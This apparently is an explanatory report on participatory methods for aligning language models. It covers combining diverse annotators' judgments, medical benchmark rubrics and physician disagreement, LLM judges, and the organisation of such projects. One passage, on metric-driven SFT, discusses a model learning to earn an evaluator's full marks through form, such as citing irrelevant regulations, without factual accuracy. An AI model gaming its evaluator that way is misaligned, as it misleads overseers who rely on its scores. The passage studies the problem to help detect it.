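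A project can go further and use a separate model for each group. In Modular Pluralism, which *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) presents as a significant advance, a general model works with several smaller models that represent particular communities, and another model can summarise their views. Maintaining a model for each group is expensive. The same paper describes a cheaper method, Group Preference Optimization, which adapts one model to a group from a few examples. Labels would probably suit a small SFT project better than separate models, because both sides agree that stopping suddenly is dangerous and a single model can learn this from all 100 demonstrations.

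For the tablets, the merged answer seems the best of the five. The patient has time to read it, both views are compatible with the facts, and knowing that sensible people disagree may help the patient decide. A merged answer would be a poor choice for someone whose lips and tongue are swelling, because that person needs a single instruction.

### Comparing the rules in practice

Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested several aggregation rules on the same human ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025; AAAI 2026). They used DPO rather than SFT. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for 27,375 ratings in total. The answers came from a model without safety filtering,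 which the researchers sometimes told to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

In Ali and colleagues' study, about three people rated each of 1,761 different answers. Raters gave differing scores to 85.3% of the answers. That figure counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement, so it overstates how often people held opposing views. Ratings also differed between groups. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. The paper describes this as men rating answers "18% less toxic", but the figure is an odds ratio and doesn't measure the difference in toxicity scores. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black than for White participants.

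The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the untrained models.

| Rule for combining toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
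| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Who gave the ratings mattered too, but less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084. For emotional awareness, which GPT-4o-mini judged as present or absent, models scored 0.049 higher when trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher when trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

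In other experiments, Ali and colleagues compared rating scales and training methods. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a two-point version by 0.198. When they trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, by only 0.020. DPO reduced toxicity more when they trained for low toxicity alone.

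### Does including more people make a model safer?

Ali and colleagues show that the aggregation rule matters. The rule that kept every rating reduced toxicity most, and they conclude from this that "inclusive approaches enhance safety outcomes". There are several reasons to doubt that including minority views caused the improvement.

Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, with no statistically significant difference. But an average hides dissent. If three people rate an answer 2, 3 and 5, the average rounds to 3 and nobody can tell that one of them found it highly toxic. A majority vote on those ratings is a three-way tie, which the researchers broke at random. Such ties must be fairly common with three raters and five options, which would explain why majority voting did little better than using one rater's score. Averages and fine scales both retain information about the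 degree of toxicity, and this may have helped more than including dissenting ratings.

The rules also left different amounts of data. The rule that kept every rating could use all 5,475 toxicity ratings, while the averaging, majority and single-rater rules reduced them to one score for each of the 1,761 answers. Raters differed on between 84.5% and 86.2% of answers, depending on the quality being rated, so only about 240 to 270 answers can have had a unanimous toxicity score. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity leaves fewer examples, but they don't report how many training pairs each rule produced or describe trying to equalise them. The weak result for consensus may therefore be mostly due to its tiny dataset. Size cannot explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both rules started with one score per answer. Retraining with the same number of pairs for every rule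 would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of dataset size.

The measure of safety was also narrow. GPT-4o-mini scored answers for rudeness, threats and attacks on groups, so a polite answer that recommended a fatal dose would count as safe. Two experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed 85% of the time, but no participant rated the trained models. The lack of participant ratings matters most for the comparison between groups. If GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness are closer to those of White liberals, models trained on White liberals' ratings will score higher whether or not Black or conservative users would prefer them. All seven models were also "uncensored" versions, which were unusually toxic before training and so had more room to improve.

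Finally, a model can be trained on contributors' disagreement and still not express it in its answers. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model gave one answer per prompt, and DPO can make a model almost certain to give an answer that only a modest majority preferred. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the models kept any minority's view. It also tested toxicity, which nearly everyone wants less of. With the tablets, contributors disagree about which direction is better, and a single score like the one for toxicity would hide the question the team needs to settle.

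The study gives an SFT team good reason to collect graded judgments from reviewers and to be wary of discarding every item they disagree on. NADA's reviewers dropped the few questions they could not agree on, but a project on a more contested subject could lose most of its demonstrations that way.

### Views that never enter the data

Jury learning, which dates from 2022, was an earlier alternative to using a single majority label. It trains a model to predict how each annotator would judge an item. The developer then specifies a jury, perhaps six patients, three carers and three pharmacists, and the system combines the jurors' predicted verdicts. The developer therefore has to state openly whose judgment counts. But a predicted vote is still a proxy, and it has the weakness that Delgado's interviewee described, because the real jurors might have changed their minds.

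The DICES dataset (2023) treated disagreement about the safety of chatbot conversations as information in its own right. The number of raters per item matters because a small panel can misrepresent the population. If 30% of people hold a view, three random raters will all lack it about 34% of the time, and two or more will share it, outvoting the majority view, about 22% of the time. PRISM (2024) covered variation in preferences by recording how a demographically balanced group of people judged answers from 21 models in conversations that often concerned values.

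Choosing annotators carefully does not help if the answers they see are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, annotators who want a religious one have to choose a secular one anyway, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort.

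To find out how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests. For most of the requests, the answers differed along two dimensions that social scientists use to compare cultures: traditional or religious versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus individual autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country. When the researchers gave 21 language models the same requests in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and autonomy. Only 41% of participants' preference scores fell in that region.

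Zhang and colleagues then tried to use PRISM's candidate answers to teach models each of the four values. SFT, DPO, GRPO and instructions in the prompt all worked poorly because the candidates varied too little. The researchers therefore asked one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". Compared with ordinary sampling, this raised the share of four-response sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that stressed security from 30% to 53%. All the training methods then worked better, and candidates written this way by one model beat ordinary samples from 21 models.

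The team used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 sets of answers, so a view that 30% of people hold would be missing among a set's annotators less than 3% of the time. People also explained their choice for 44% of the annotations. Compared with PRISM, the dataset has more varied answers to choose from and enough overlap between annotators to estimate how opinion divides on a prompt.

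For participatory SFT, it is partly a warning that contributors who pick or edit a model's drafts may never think of the religious reply. The method that produced a fifth of NADA's answers has this drawback. A team that wants to save its writers time could at least prompt the model for several drafts that reflect different values. The range of values would still depend on the model, so the team should check the drafts against what its own contributors say they want.

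### When the principles themselves conflict

A detailed normative framework can reduce disagreement between contributors, but it won't remove it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators to judges, who have to apply general principles to cases the principles don't settle. It calls the freedom this gives annotators "discretion" and distinguishes three situations. In a *consensus*, at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it. In a *conflict*, principles favour different answers. In *indifference*, no principle favours either answer.

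Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI to two public sets of preference pairs about safety, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. They used GPT-4o to label which answer in each pair better satisfied each principle. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Human annotators had to favour one principle over another in those pairs, so the researchers could infer their priorities by counting how often their choices followed each principle. In Anthropic's data, annotators tended to favour rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty over being helpful or protecting free speech, but they did not favour any principle every time.

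Annotators also went against the principles when all the relevant ones favored the same answer. They chose the other answer in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's data. In the Peking University data, they did so in 14% to 20% of cases, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

That word is too strong for the evidence. The researchers chose the 21 principles themselves, so an annotator who went against them may have been following a principle that wasn't on the list. A "consensus" can also consist of a single principle if the other twenty are neutral. The researchers treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct reading of each principle, a limitation they acknowledge, so it is unsurprising that GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time. The calculation also treats everyone who labelled a dataset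 as one annotator, so two people who each apply a consistent but different standard will look like one inconsistent person.

The study also tested whether training passes on the annotators' priorities. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data ranked 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the humans. For the two language models trained against those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, slightly worse than before the training. Part of the gap may come from the test, in which each model had to choose the better of two answers. The first language model went against the consensus 67% of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may have been bad at the task. The experiment did not cover SFT.

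SFT writers have even more discretion than these annotators because they decide what the answer contains as well as which principle comes first, as in the PALMS answer about hiding a scar. Buyl and colleagues call for datasets that document these decisions and the reasons for them. Each SFT writer could note which principles seemed relevant to a demonstration and which one they put first.

Such notes would help the team tell different kinds of disagreement apart. If two answers differ only in ways that don't matter under the principles, such as whether they start with sympathy or with the risk, the team can keep both. If an answer goes against a consensus, the team needs to talk with its writer, who may have made a mistake or noticed something the framework lacks.

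Suppose that "prevent harm" and "respect the patient's choice" conflict in 50 demonstrations about different medicines, and that preventing harm takes priority in 35 of them. The writers may all put preventing harm first for medicines that are dangerous to stop and choice first for the rest. If so, they agree on an unwritten rule, which the team should add to the framework. But if some writers always put preventing harm first and others always put choice first, they disagree about values. A better specification won't resolve that disagreement, so whoever has authority over the framework must choose between a vote, a merged answer and a label.

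## Who decides what counts as a good answer?

After a team has settled its framework and trained its model, somebody has to judge the model's answers, and the disagreement about the blood pressure tablets comes up again in the scoring. One reviewer would fail any answer that leaves out the danger of stopping suddenly, while another would fail an answer that offers the patient no way to deal with the dizziness. With a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry points, the two reviewers have to put a number on how much each omission matters.

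### From a question to a score

To build a metric, participants collect questions people really ask, agree on the criteria for a good answer, give each criterion a weight and mark the model's answers. People can't mark many thousands of answers, so a team often uses an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) and checks its marks against the participants' marks.

Suppose pharmacists and patients mark two answers to the question about the tablets. Answer A reads: "Don't stop. Stopping suddenly can be dangerous, and you should know better than to change prescribed medicine yourself. Speak to your doctor." Answer B reads: "Ask your doctor or pharmacist this week about a different tablet. Which one do you take, and have you fainted or fallen? Until then, stand up slowly and don't drive when you feel dizzy."

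The two groups agree on five criteria but divide the points differently.

| Criterion | Pharmacists' points | Patients' points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that stopping suddenly can be dangerous | 10 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Tells the patient to ask a professional about the tablets | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks which tablet it is, and about fainting or falls | 3 | 5 | No | Yes |
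| Gives the patient something safe to do in the meantime | 3 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Talks down to the patient | −1 | −3 | Yes | No |

HealthBench, the medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, has a simple scoring rule, which Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) set out in *JHealthBench-L*, their adaptation of the test for Japan:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria the answer meets}}{\text{total of the positive points}}$$

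With the pharmacists' weights, A scores (10 + 4 − 1)/20 = 0.65 and B scores (4 + 3 + 3)/20 = 0.50. With the patients' weights, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.75, so the ranking reverses even though the criteria and marks are the same.

Only the criteria on which the answers differ affect the ranking. A wins if the warning is worth more points than the question, the practical advice and the penalty combined. The pharmacists gave the warning 10 points and the other three a total of 7, so A wins under their weights. The patients gave the warning 5 points and the other three a total of 14, so B wins under theirs. Averaging the two sets of weights would put B ahead by 0.625 to 0.475 and, like the averages in the study of toxicity ratings, would hide the disagreement between the groups.

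Adding up points also lets politeness and practical tips make up for a dangerous omission. If the pharmacists think no answer should pass without the warning, they need a rule that fails any answer lacking it, because points from enough other criteria can outweigh any finite weight given to the warning.

When the team checks an LLM judge, it should compare marks on each criterion, because errors can cancel out in the total. If the judge wrongly credits B with the warning but misses B's question about the tablet, B still scores 0.75 under the patients' weights.

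### A benchmark from Indian health organisations

Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, followed these steps for health chatbots in India. Their benchmark, Samiksha, came out of a mid-2025 collaboration between Microsoft Research India, the data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public involvement in AI.

The researchers first interviewed five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already deployed a chatbot. The organisations described what people ask and what separates a good reply from a poor one. The researchers sorted the topics into eight themes, from maternal health to care of the elderly, and Karya then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write questions about them. Their 810 questions include how to control diabetes without taking tablets, whether papaya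 leaves help against dengue, and how to complain about a public health centre that demands money.

The organisations influenced the criteria, but the researchers wrote them. The four criteria were clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, apparent accuracy, and completeness without wordiness. In the instructions for the LLM judges, each was worth 2 points for "yes", 1 for "somewhat" and 0 for "no", so all four had equal weight.

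Some of the organisations' advice was left out at this step. They had stressed that a chatbot should begin by asking for details that people often omit, and that it should consider a user's family and social situation. The researchers were testing single replies, and neither point became a separate criterion. The organisations also disagreed. One favoured a reassuring, slightly optimistic tone, and another wanted complete facts with references. A general criterion such as "helpfulness" is compatible with both views because it leaves the choice to whoever marks the answer.

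Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, marked three models' answers and compared them in pairs. Alibaba's Qwen3 had the highest average mark, followed closely by the Indian model Sarvam-M, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B last. The human raters also preferred Qwen3 in the paired comparisons. Two LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, also served as judges. GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M, but Sarvam-M, perhaps surprisingly, did not favour its own answers.

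The LLM judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people penalised missing information and small factual errors. The judges' scores correlated with the human scores for the same answers at only about 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.40, so agreement between two LLM judges is poor evidence that either agrees with users.

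The judges were not necessarily wrong every time they differed from people. Scores bunched near the maximum can't correlate strongly with anything, and the human raters said they found accuracy hard to assess. Disagreement between people scoring the same answer would also limit how well any judge could match them. Hamna and colleagues suggest that LLM judges do a rough first ranking and people check the most important or risky cases. People would still need to score the middle of that ranking, where a judge gives both answers full marks.

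### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI gave professionals a larger part in writing the criteria. The 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, which adds points for desirable content and subtracts points for errors and risks. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

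According to the survey, the best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. They also remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the models' answers by editing them in tests from September 2024. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 outscored those of physicians.

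OpenAI followed this in 2026 with *HealthBench Professional*, which tests tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as advice about a patient's care, documentation and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores at launch:

| Source of the answers | Score out of 100 |
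|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

These scores don't show that a model is a better doctor. An answer earns points for each item on a list, which favors a model that can easily mention everything over a physician who may leave out whatever seems unnecessary. The conversations are also atypical. About a third came from physicians trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest cases are over-represented by a factor of 3.5, as Becker's Physician Leadership reports in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI built the test and entered its own models. It selected examples that were difficult for its current models, which probably lowered their scores, but it also decided what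 the test would cover.

Criteria can also depend on where the people who write them practise. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, replacing foreign emergency numbers, guidelines and insurance rules, and compared the result with a plain machine translation. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly the same, but verdicts on the adapted criteria changed 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when the grader simply repeated its marking. A developer choosing between models might not notice the difference, but a team using verdicts from the plain translation to pick demonstrations for SFT would reject some answers that are right in Japan and keep others that are wrong there.

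### How often do clinicians disagree?

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the HealthBench physicians on whether a model's answer met a particular criterion. At least two physicians judged each answer against each criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Much of that agreement could be due to chance. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. If every case had exactly two judges, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.36. GPT-4.1's marks matched the physicians' with an F1 score of 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match. That is about as closely as the physicians matched one another, which is a reasonable standard for an automatic grader but not a demanding one.

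Differences in how strictly physicians mark explain little of their disagreement. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The criterion being marked explained another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was unexplained. Removing the votes of seven outliers reduced the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so replacing the strictest physicians would achieve very little.

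When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain. The odds did not rise when the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest adding the missing information to test questions, but note that this kind of uncertainty, too, explains only about 3% of the variation.

Following their suggestion by naming the medicine in the question about the tablets would probably help physicians agree on the right advice, but the test would no longer show whether a model asks for the name. Physicians disagreed most, 30% of the time, on whether answers sought the context they needed. A team could instead leave the question vague and write a more exact criterion, so that graders check whether the answer asks for the medicine's name and don't have to decide whether it "seeks enough context".

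Mental-health answers may be even harder to mark consistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which clinicians' agreement on major depression reached a kappa of only 0.28 despite detailed diagnostic criteria. Those clinicians were diagnosing patients, not rating a chatbot, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. Still, it suggests that a team writing demonstrations about depression should measure its clinicians' agreement before treating any one clinician's mark as correct.

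### Errors and objections that no criterion covers

Suppose answer B also told the patient to take a hundred times the normal dose of a travel-sickness tablet for the dizziness. The answer would still score 0.75 on the patients' weights, because none of the five criteria covers other medicines.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in three medical benchmarks, including both versions of HealthBench. They had one model, without access to the rubric, insert a single error such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction into an otherwise unchanged answer. In a sample of the altered answers, clinical reviewers judged 80.3% of the time that the error would change a diagnosis or treatment. Under the rubrics, the altered answer often scored the same as the original. The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the relevant fact and worst when the error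 was an addition that the rubric writers had not anticipated.

An earlier experiment in the same study helps explain why. The researchers used detailed, model-written rubrics to grade pairs of correct and false answers. On the hardest pairs, the rubrics separated the two with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed the criteria that checked specific facts, the score fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Criteria such as relevance and completeness did little to separate true answers from false ones.

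Adding criteria for known errors helped, as did checking answers against retrieved documents, but both methods also flagged some of the original answers. Someone also has to foresee an error before they can write a criterion for it. Pharmacists can list the common dangers of blood pressure tablets, but not everything a model might invent. Their rubric should at least include one open criterion, such as "contains no other dangerous advice", for someone with the relevant knowledge to mark.

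Fixed categories can exclude objections as well as errors. In *Just a Strange Pic*, presented at the 2025 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), Wang, Díaz and colleagues studied 5,372 comments by people rating the safety of AI-generated images. The 637 annotators could label an image as biased, sexually explicit or violent, and could add an optional comment. Many gave reasons that did not fit the labels. They found distorted faces frightening, mistook red paint for blood or worried that a child hanging from a roof would fall. They mentioned fear more than any other emotion, often in comments on images they had not rated as harmful.

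A third of the annotators left no comments, so the comments can't show how common such reactions were. The study also used GPT-4o to detect moral concerns in the comments, but when checked against human labels, it found only a fifth of the texts that expressed "purity", a concern related to disgust. The comments themselves are better evidence than GPT-4o's results. They show that people who seem to disagree about a label may be objecting to different things, or to something the developer provided no label for.

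The study covered images, but the same could happen with text. A patient might rate an answer as accurate, clear and polite and still write, "This would have frightened me into taking nothing at all." A team that collected only ratings would miss that comment, but if it read comments during a pilot, it could turn this one into a new criterion, much as the measures in the CALMA pilots came from open discussion.

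### When the metric becomes the training target

A team can use the metric to choose training data as well as to evaluate a finished model. This saves a great deal of human work, but the model can then learn to score well through flaws the metric misses.

Jin, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this with SFT in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, an AAAI conference paper. With medical ethics researchers, they chose 12 sensitive areas, such as organ transplants and assisted reproduction, and extracted 1,278 rules from 260 Chinese laws, standards and guidelines. Six annotators then labelled models' answers on six yes-or-no points. Two covered risks: whether the answer broke a law or stated a falsehood, and whether it encouraged unsafe behaviour. The other four covered whether it recognised the ethical issue, cited a rule, gave practical advice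 and showed empathy. An answer with either risk scored −1, whatever its other merits.

The paper calls the six "expert annotators", but its ethics statement describes them as undergraduates aged 18 to 20 with training in medicine and ethics. They may be well able to check an answer against a written rule, but they are less qualified to judge whether medical advice is safe in practice.

The researchers used 424 labelled items to train a 32-billion-parameter model as an evaluator, and held back 216 to test it. It reached at least 97% accuracy on every point. The evaluator then replaced the annotators. A very large DeepSeek model wrote several answers to each new question, the evaluator discarded any without full marks, and the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. They repeated the cycle five times, adding questions on topics where the small model was still weak.

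| Measure | Before training | After five rounds | The large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ethics score (−1 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Answers with a risk | 16.2% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Ethical and legal knowledge | 26.8% | 43.1% | 60.2% |
| Drug safety | 34.7% | 52.8% | 88.4% |
| Emergency care | 41.0% | 61.6% | 89.1% |

The first two rows come from open questions about ethics, and the last three from tests with fixed answers. The small model's ethics score was well ahead of that of the model whose answers it had copied, but it still got nearly half of the drug-safety questions wrong.

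Part of the ethics gain is surely real, since the model also improved on the fixed-answer tests, which do not depend on the evaluator's opinion. But a model trained only on answers with full marks will learn whatever earns full marks, which could include citing a regulation in every reply, whether or not the regulation applies. The label closest to factual accuracy stayed unstable across the five rounds while the others improved, as one would expect if the model had learned the form of a good answer faster than its content.

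A measure becomes less reliable once somebody optimises for it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. The evaluator's 97% accuracy does not rule this out, because the annotators had labelled answers from 12 existing models, and the evaluator may make more mistakes on answers from a model trained to score well on it. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factual.

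Jin and colleagues do not report a test for this, and their results include no human ratings of the final model's answers. As a fairly simple test, people who had not labelled the evaluator's training data could have marked a fresh sample of answers after each round, without seeing the evaluator's scores. If the evaluator's scores kept rising while the human scores levelled off, the team would know to stop. One annotator in the study could label 60 answers in about two and a half hours, so marking 60 after each of the five rounds would have taken one person less than 13 hours.

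### How experts can drop out of an evaluation

A team may plan to keep experts involved and then replace them one task at a time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in a group at a private American university. One researcher spent 12 weeks with the group's three developers while they built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching.

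The developers first drafted criteria from online guides and found them too generic. They then held three workshops, each with two teaching experts, who revised the draft and compared an LLM judge's scores with their own opinions. The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but several found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the judge's scores, which one expert asked to be able to do, so most of their edits were small.

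The team next asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers. This soon proved too tedious, because the experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify each score. The developers took over, confident after the workshops that they knew how an expert would judge. They also adjusted the LLM judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the manual ones, though small changes to the instructions could still alter the scores. The results then guided further fine-tuning.

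In Coyne's terms, the experts had started as a source of evidence, and the developers ended up applying what they remembered of the experts' judgment to new cases. That may be accurate enough for obvious mistakes, but it is riskier for the difficult cases, which were the reason the team had wanted experts.

The developers also dropped or replaced criteria on which most scores were perfect, because these did not help distinguish their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This is sensible for comparing two models but could be dangerous for a safety standard. If both models warn about stopping the tablets suddenly, a criterion that checks for the warning does not distinguish them, but it would reveal if a later version had lost the warning.

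The study covered one small team, and the experts trusted the university that employed the team, so the findings don't show how often other developers do the same. But the study does describe how evaluation could plausibly shift from experts to developers without anyone deciding to exclude the experts.

### Marking one's own work

People who wrote a standard can apply it well but are less able to notice what it lacks. They may also prefer answers that sound like their own. The NADA study could not rule out this bias when its three team leads judged the models.

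Hisada and colleagues used separate assessors to reduce this risk. After one specialist had edited each Japanese rubric, two physicians who had not worked on that case reviewed it without knowing whether a criterion came from the translation, a language model or the specialist. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. But when they used the criteria to mark a model's answers, they agreed on only 75.6% of the items, with a kappa of 0.51. Physicians can accept nearly all of a rubric's wording and still apply it differently, so a team should have its assessors mark some answers before finalizing the rubric.

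Separate assessors who receive the authors' questions will still miss whatever those questions leave out. The remedy is to have other people write new prompts. Samiksha shows why the source matters. Its writers tended to produce less urgent questions than people ask in practice, and an example about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites. The researchers also had 780 questions based on real chatbot logs, but left them out of the scoring because many made little sense outside the original conversation. Restoring the context would take work, but those questions could reveal needs that nobody thought of in a writing session.

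Affected users can judge things that neither the authors nor other professionals can, such as whether they understand an answer and could act on it. But it is hard to recruit users who resemble the people affected. Samiksha's 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and 14 had undergraduate or graduate education, whereas many of the organisations' clients are poor or live in rural areas. Users are also less suited to checking facts, as the raters said.

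For the blood pressure tablets, the team could show the model's answer to patients who did not help write the rubric and ask each what they would do next. A pharmacist could then check whether those actions were safe. If several patients read a high-scoring answer and said they would stop taking the tablets that evening, the team would have found a fault in both the rubric and the answer.

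## How is such a project organised, and what does it cost?

Suppose a hospital decides to work with patients, pharmacists and an ethicist to train a model that answers questions about medicines. If the patients join after staff have chosen the topics, nobody may think to include the price of a replacement tablet. If they sign a consent form before the hospital has decided who will use the model, they can't know what they are agreeing to. The hospital therefore has to settle matters such as when patients will join and who will use the model before it recruits anyone.

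### A working sequence

The sequence below combines the practice of several projects and is untested as a whole.

| Step | Usual failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the model's use and list the people it affects | The team starts from the people it can easily reach | Write the list first, including people who will never use the model, such as carers |
| 2. Agree in writing which decisions participants control | Staff overrule participants later without telling them | Name who decides each matter, and publish every override with a reason |
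| 3. Recruit | An open call attracts keen chatbot users | Recruit through organisations people already trust, and compare the result with the list |
| 4. Train and pay | Contributors attend training and meetings for nothing | Pay for every hour the project requires |
| 5. Pilot | Instructions confuse the writers | Take about 30 answers through every step, including a short training run |
| 6. Write and review | Writers rush, and never learn why a reviewer changed their text | Limit the number of answers per day, and return edits with reasons |
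| 7. Settle disputes | The team drops whatever is contested | Send factual disputes to experts and value disputes to whoever has authority over the framework |
| 8. Train the model | Nobody can tell what the contributors' answers changed | Train a second version without them |
| 9. Show participants the result | Staff present a few good answers | Let participants put their own questions to the model before release |
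| 10. Revise | The money has run out | Set aside funds and time for a second round |
| 11. Document and maintain | Medical advice changes and the answers don't | Name an owner and a date for the next review |

The agreement in step 2 should cover every decision from the principles to the release, whatever level of participation the hospital has chosen. It should also specify what happens if the two sides disagree, because a promise to "take patients' views into account" would commit the hospital to very little. For example, the agreement could read, "The patients' panel sets the rule on stopping medicines. The hospital may refuse to release the model, but it may not change the rule without the panel's consent." The hospital then keeps the power it needs to prevent harm, and the patients know that they can't force a release.

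The pilot needs to include training a model because testing the model can reveal problems with the writing instructions. If patients ask the pilot model questions and find that every answer opens with the same warning, the team can change the instructions before paying for thousands of answers. Thirty demonstrations are enough to measure how long an answer takes to write, but too few to predict how well the final model will perform.

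### World Wide Dishes

Much of the work in a participatory project is finding people, explaining the task and fixing things that go wrong. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes this work for World Wide Dishes, a dataset of regional dishes and the customs around them. The project built the dataset to test AI systems and did not use it for SFT, but a team collecting demonstrations from the public would face many of the same problems.

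A researcher at the University of Oxford started the project in October 2023. The organisers, who eventually numbered 12, spent about six months preparing for a month-long campaign for contributions in April 2024. They built a website and an entry form, then recruited "community ambassadors" in March. More than 160 contributors and ambassadors supplied 765 dishes associated with 106 countries.

The ambassadors came from the regions they covered. They approached friends and relatives, answered questions in WhatsApp groups, held office hours, and translated and checked entries. An ambassador filled in the form for contributors in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who could not get online. Ambassadors also warned the organisers that the website had to work on slow mobile connections, and 62% of contributors used a mobile device. Before collection began, focus groups suggested extra questions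 for the form, so contributors had some influence on what the dataset recorded.

Several things went wrong:

- **Consent.** Contributors could read the consent form in their own language but did not understand it. Terms such as "cookies" needed explaining. The organisers and ambassadors wrote a short version together and linked it to the full form.
- **Image rights.** Contributors uploaded pictures from the internet that the project had no right to publish. The organisers held teaching sessions, but they still had to delete images of uncertain origin, and some cultural knowledge went with them.
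- **Recruitment.** Posts on social media brought in fewer people than personal requests. But the project had no money for contributors, so ambassadors were asking friends and family to work for nothing, and some felt uneasy about it.
- **Coverage.** The project's leaderboard showed 85 dishes from four contributors in Algeria and 33 from a single contributor in the Philippines. One ambassador noticed that Nigeria's Hausa community was under-represented and asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website.

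The leaderboard was meant to make contributing fun, but it ranked countries by number of dishes, and one enthusiast could raise a country's count alone. A patients' project that ranked hospitals by answers written would have the same weakness. Such a project would do better to show which topics and groups are still missing.

Hall and colleagues advise future projects to give mediators such as the ambassadors formal, supported roles, to work with existing community initiatives, and to pay for the work of checking rights. They also recommend letting people produce an entry together, since many contributors had phoned a mother or grandmother to find out how a dish was made. Similarly, a patient may give a better answer if she asks her husband what she was like on the old tablets. Commercial platforms, however, may treat a shared account as fraud.

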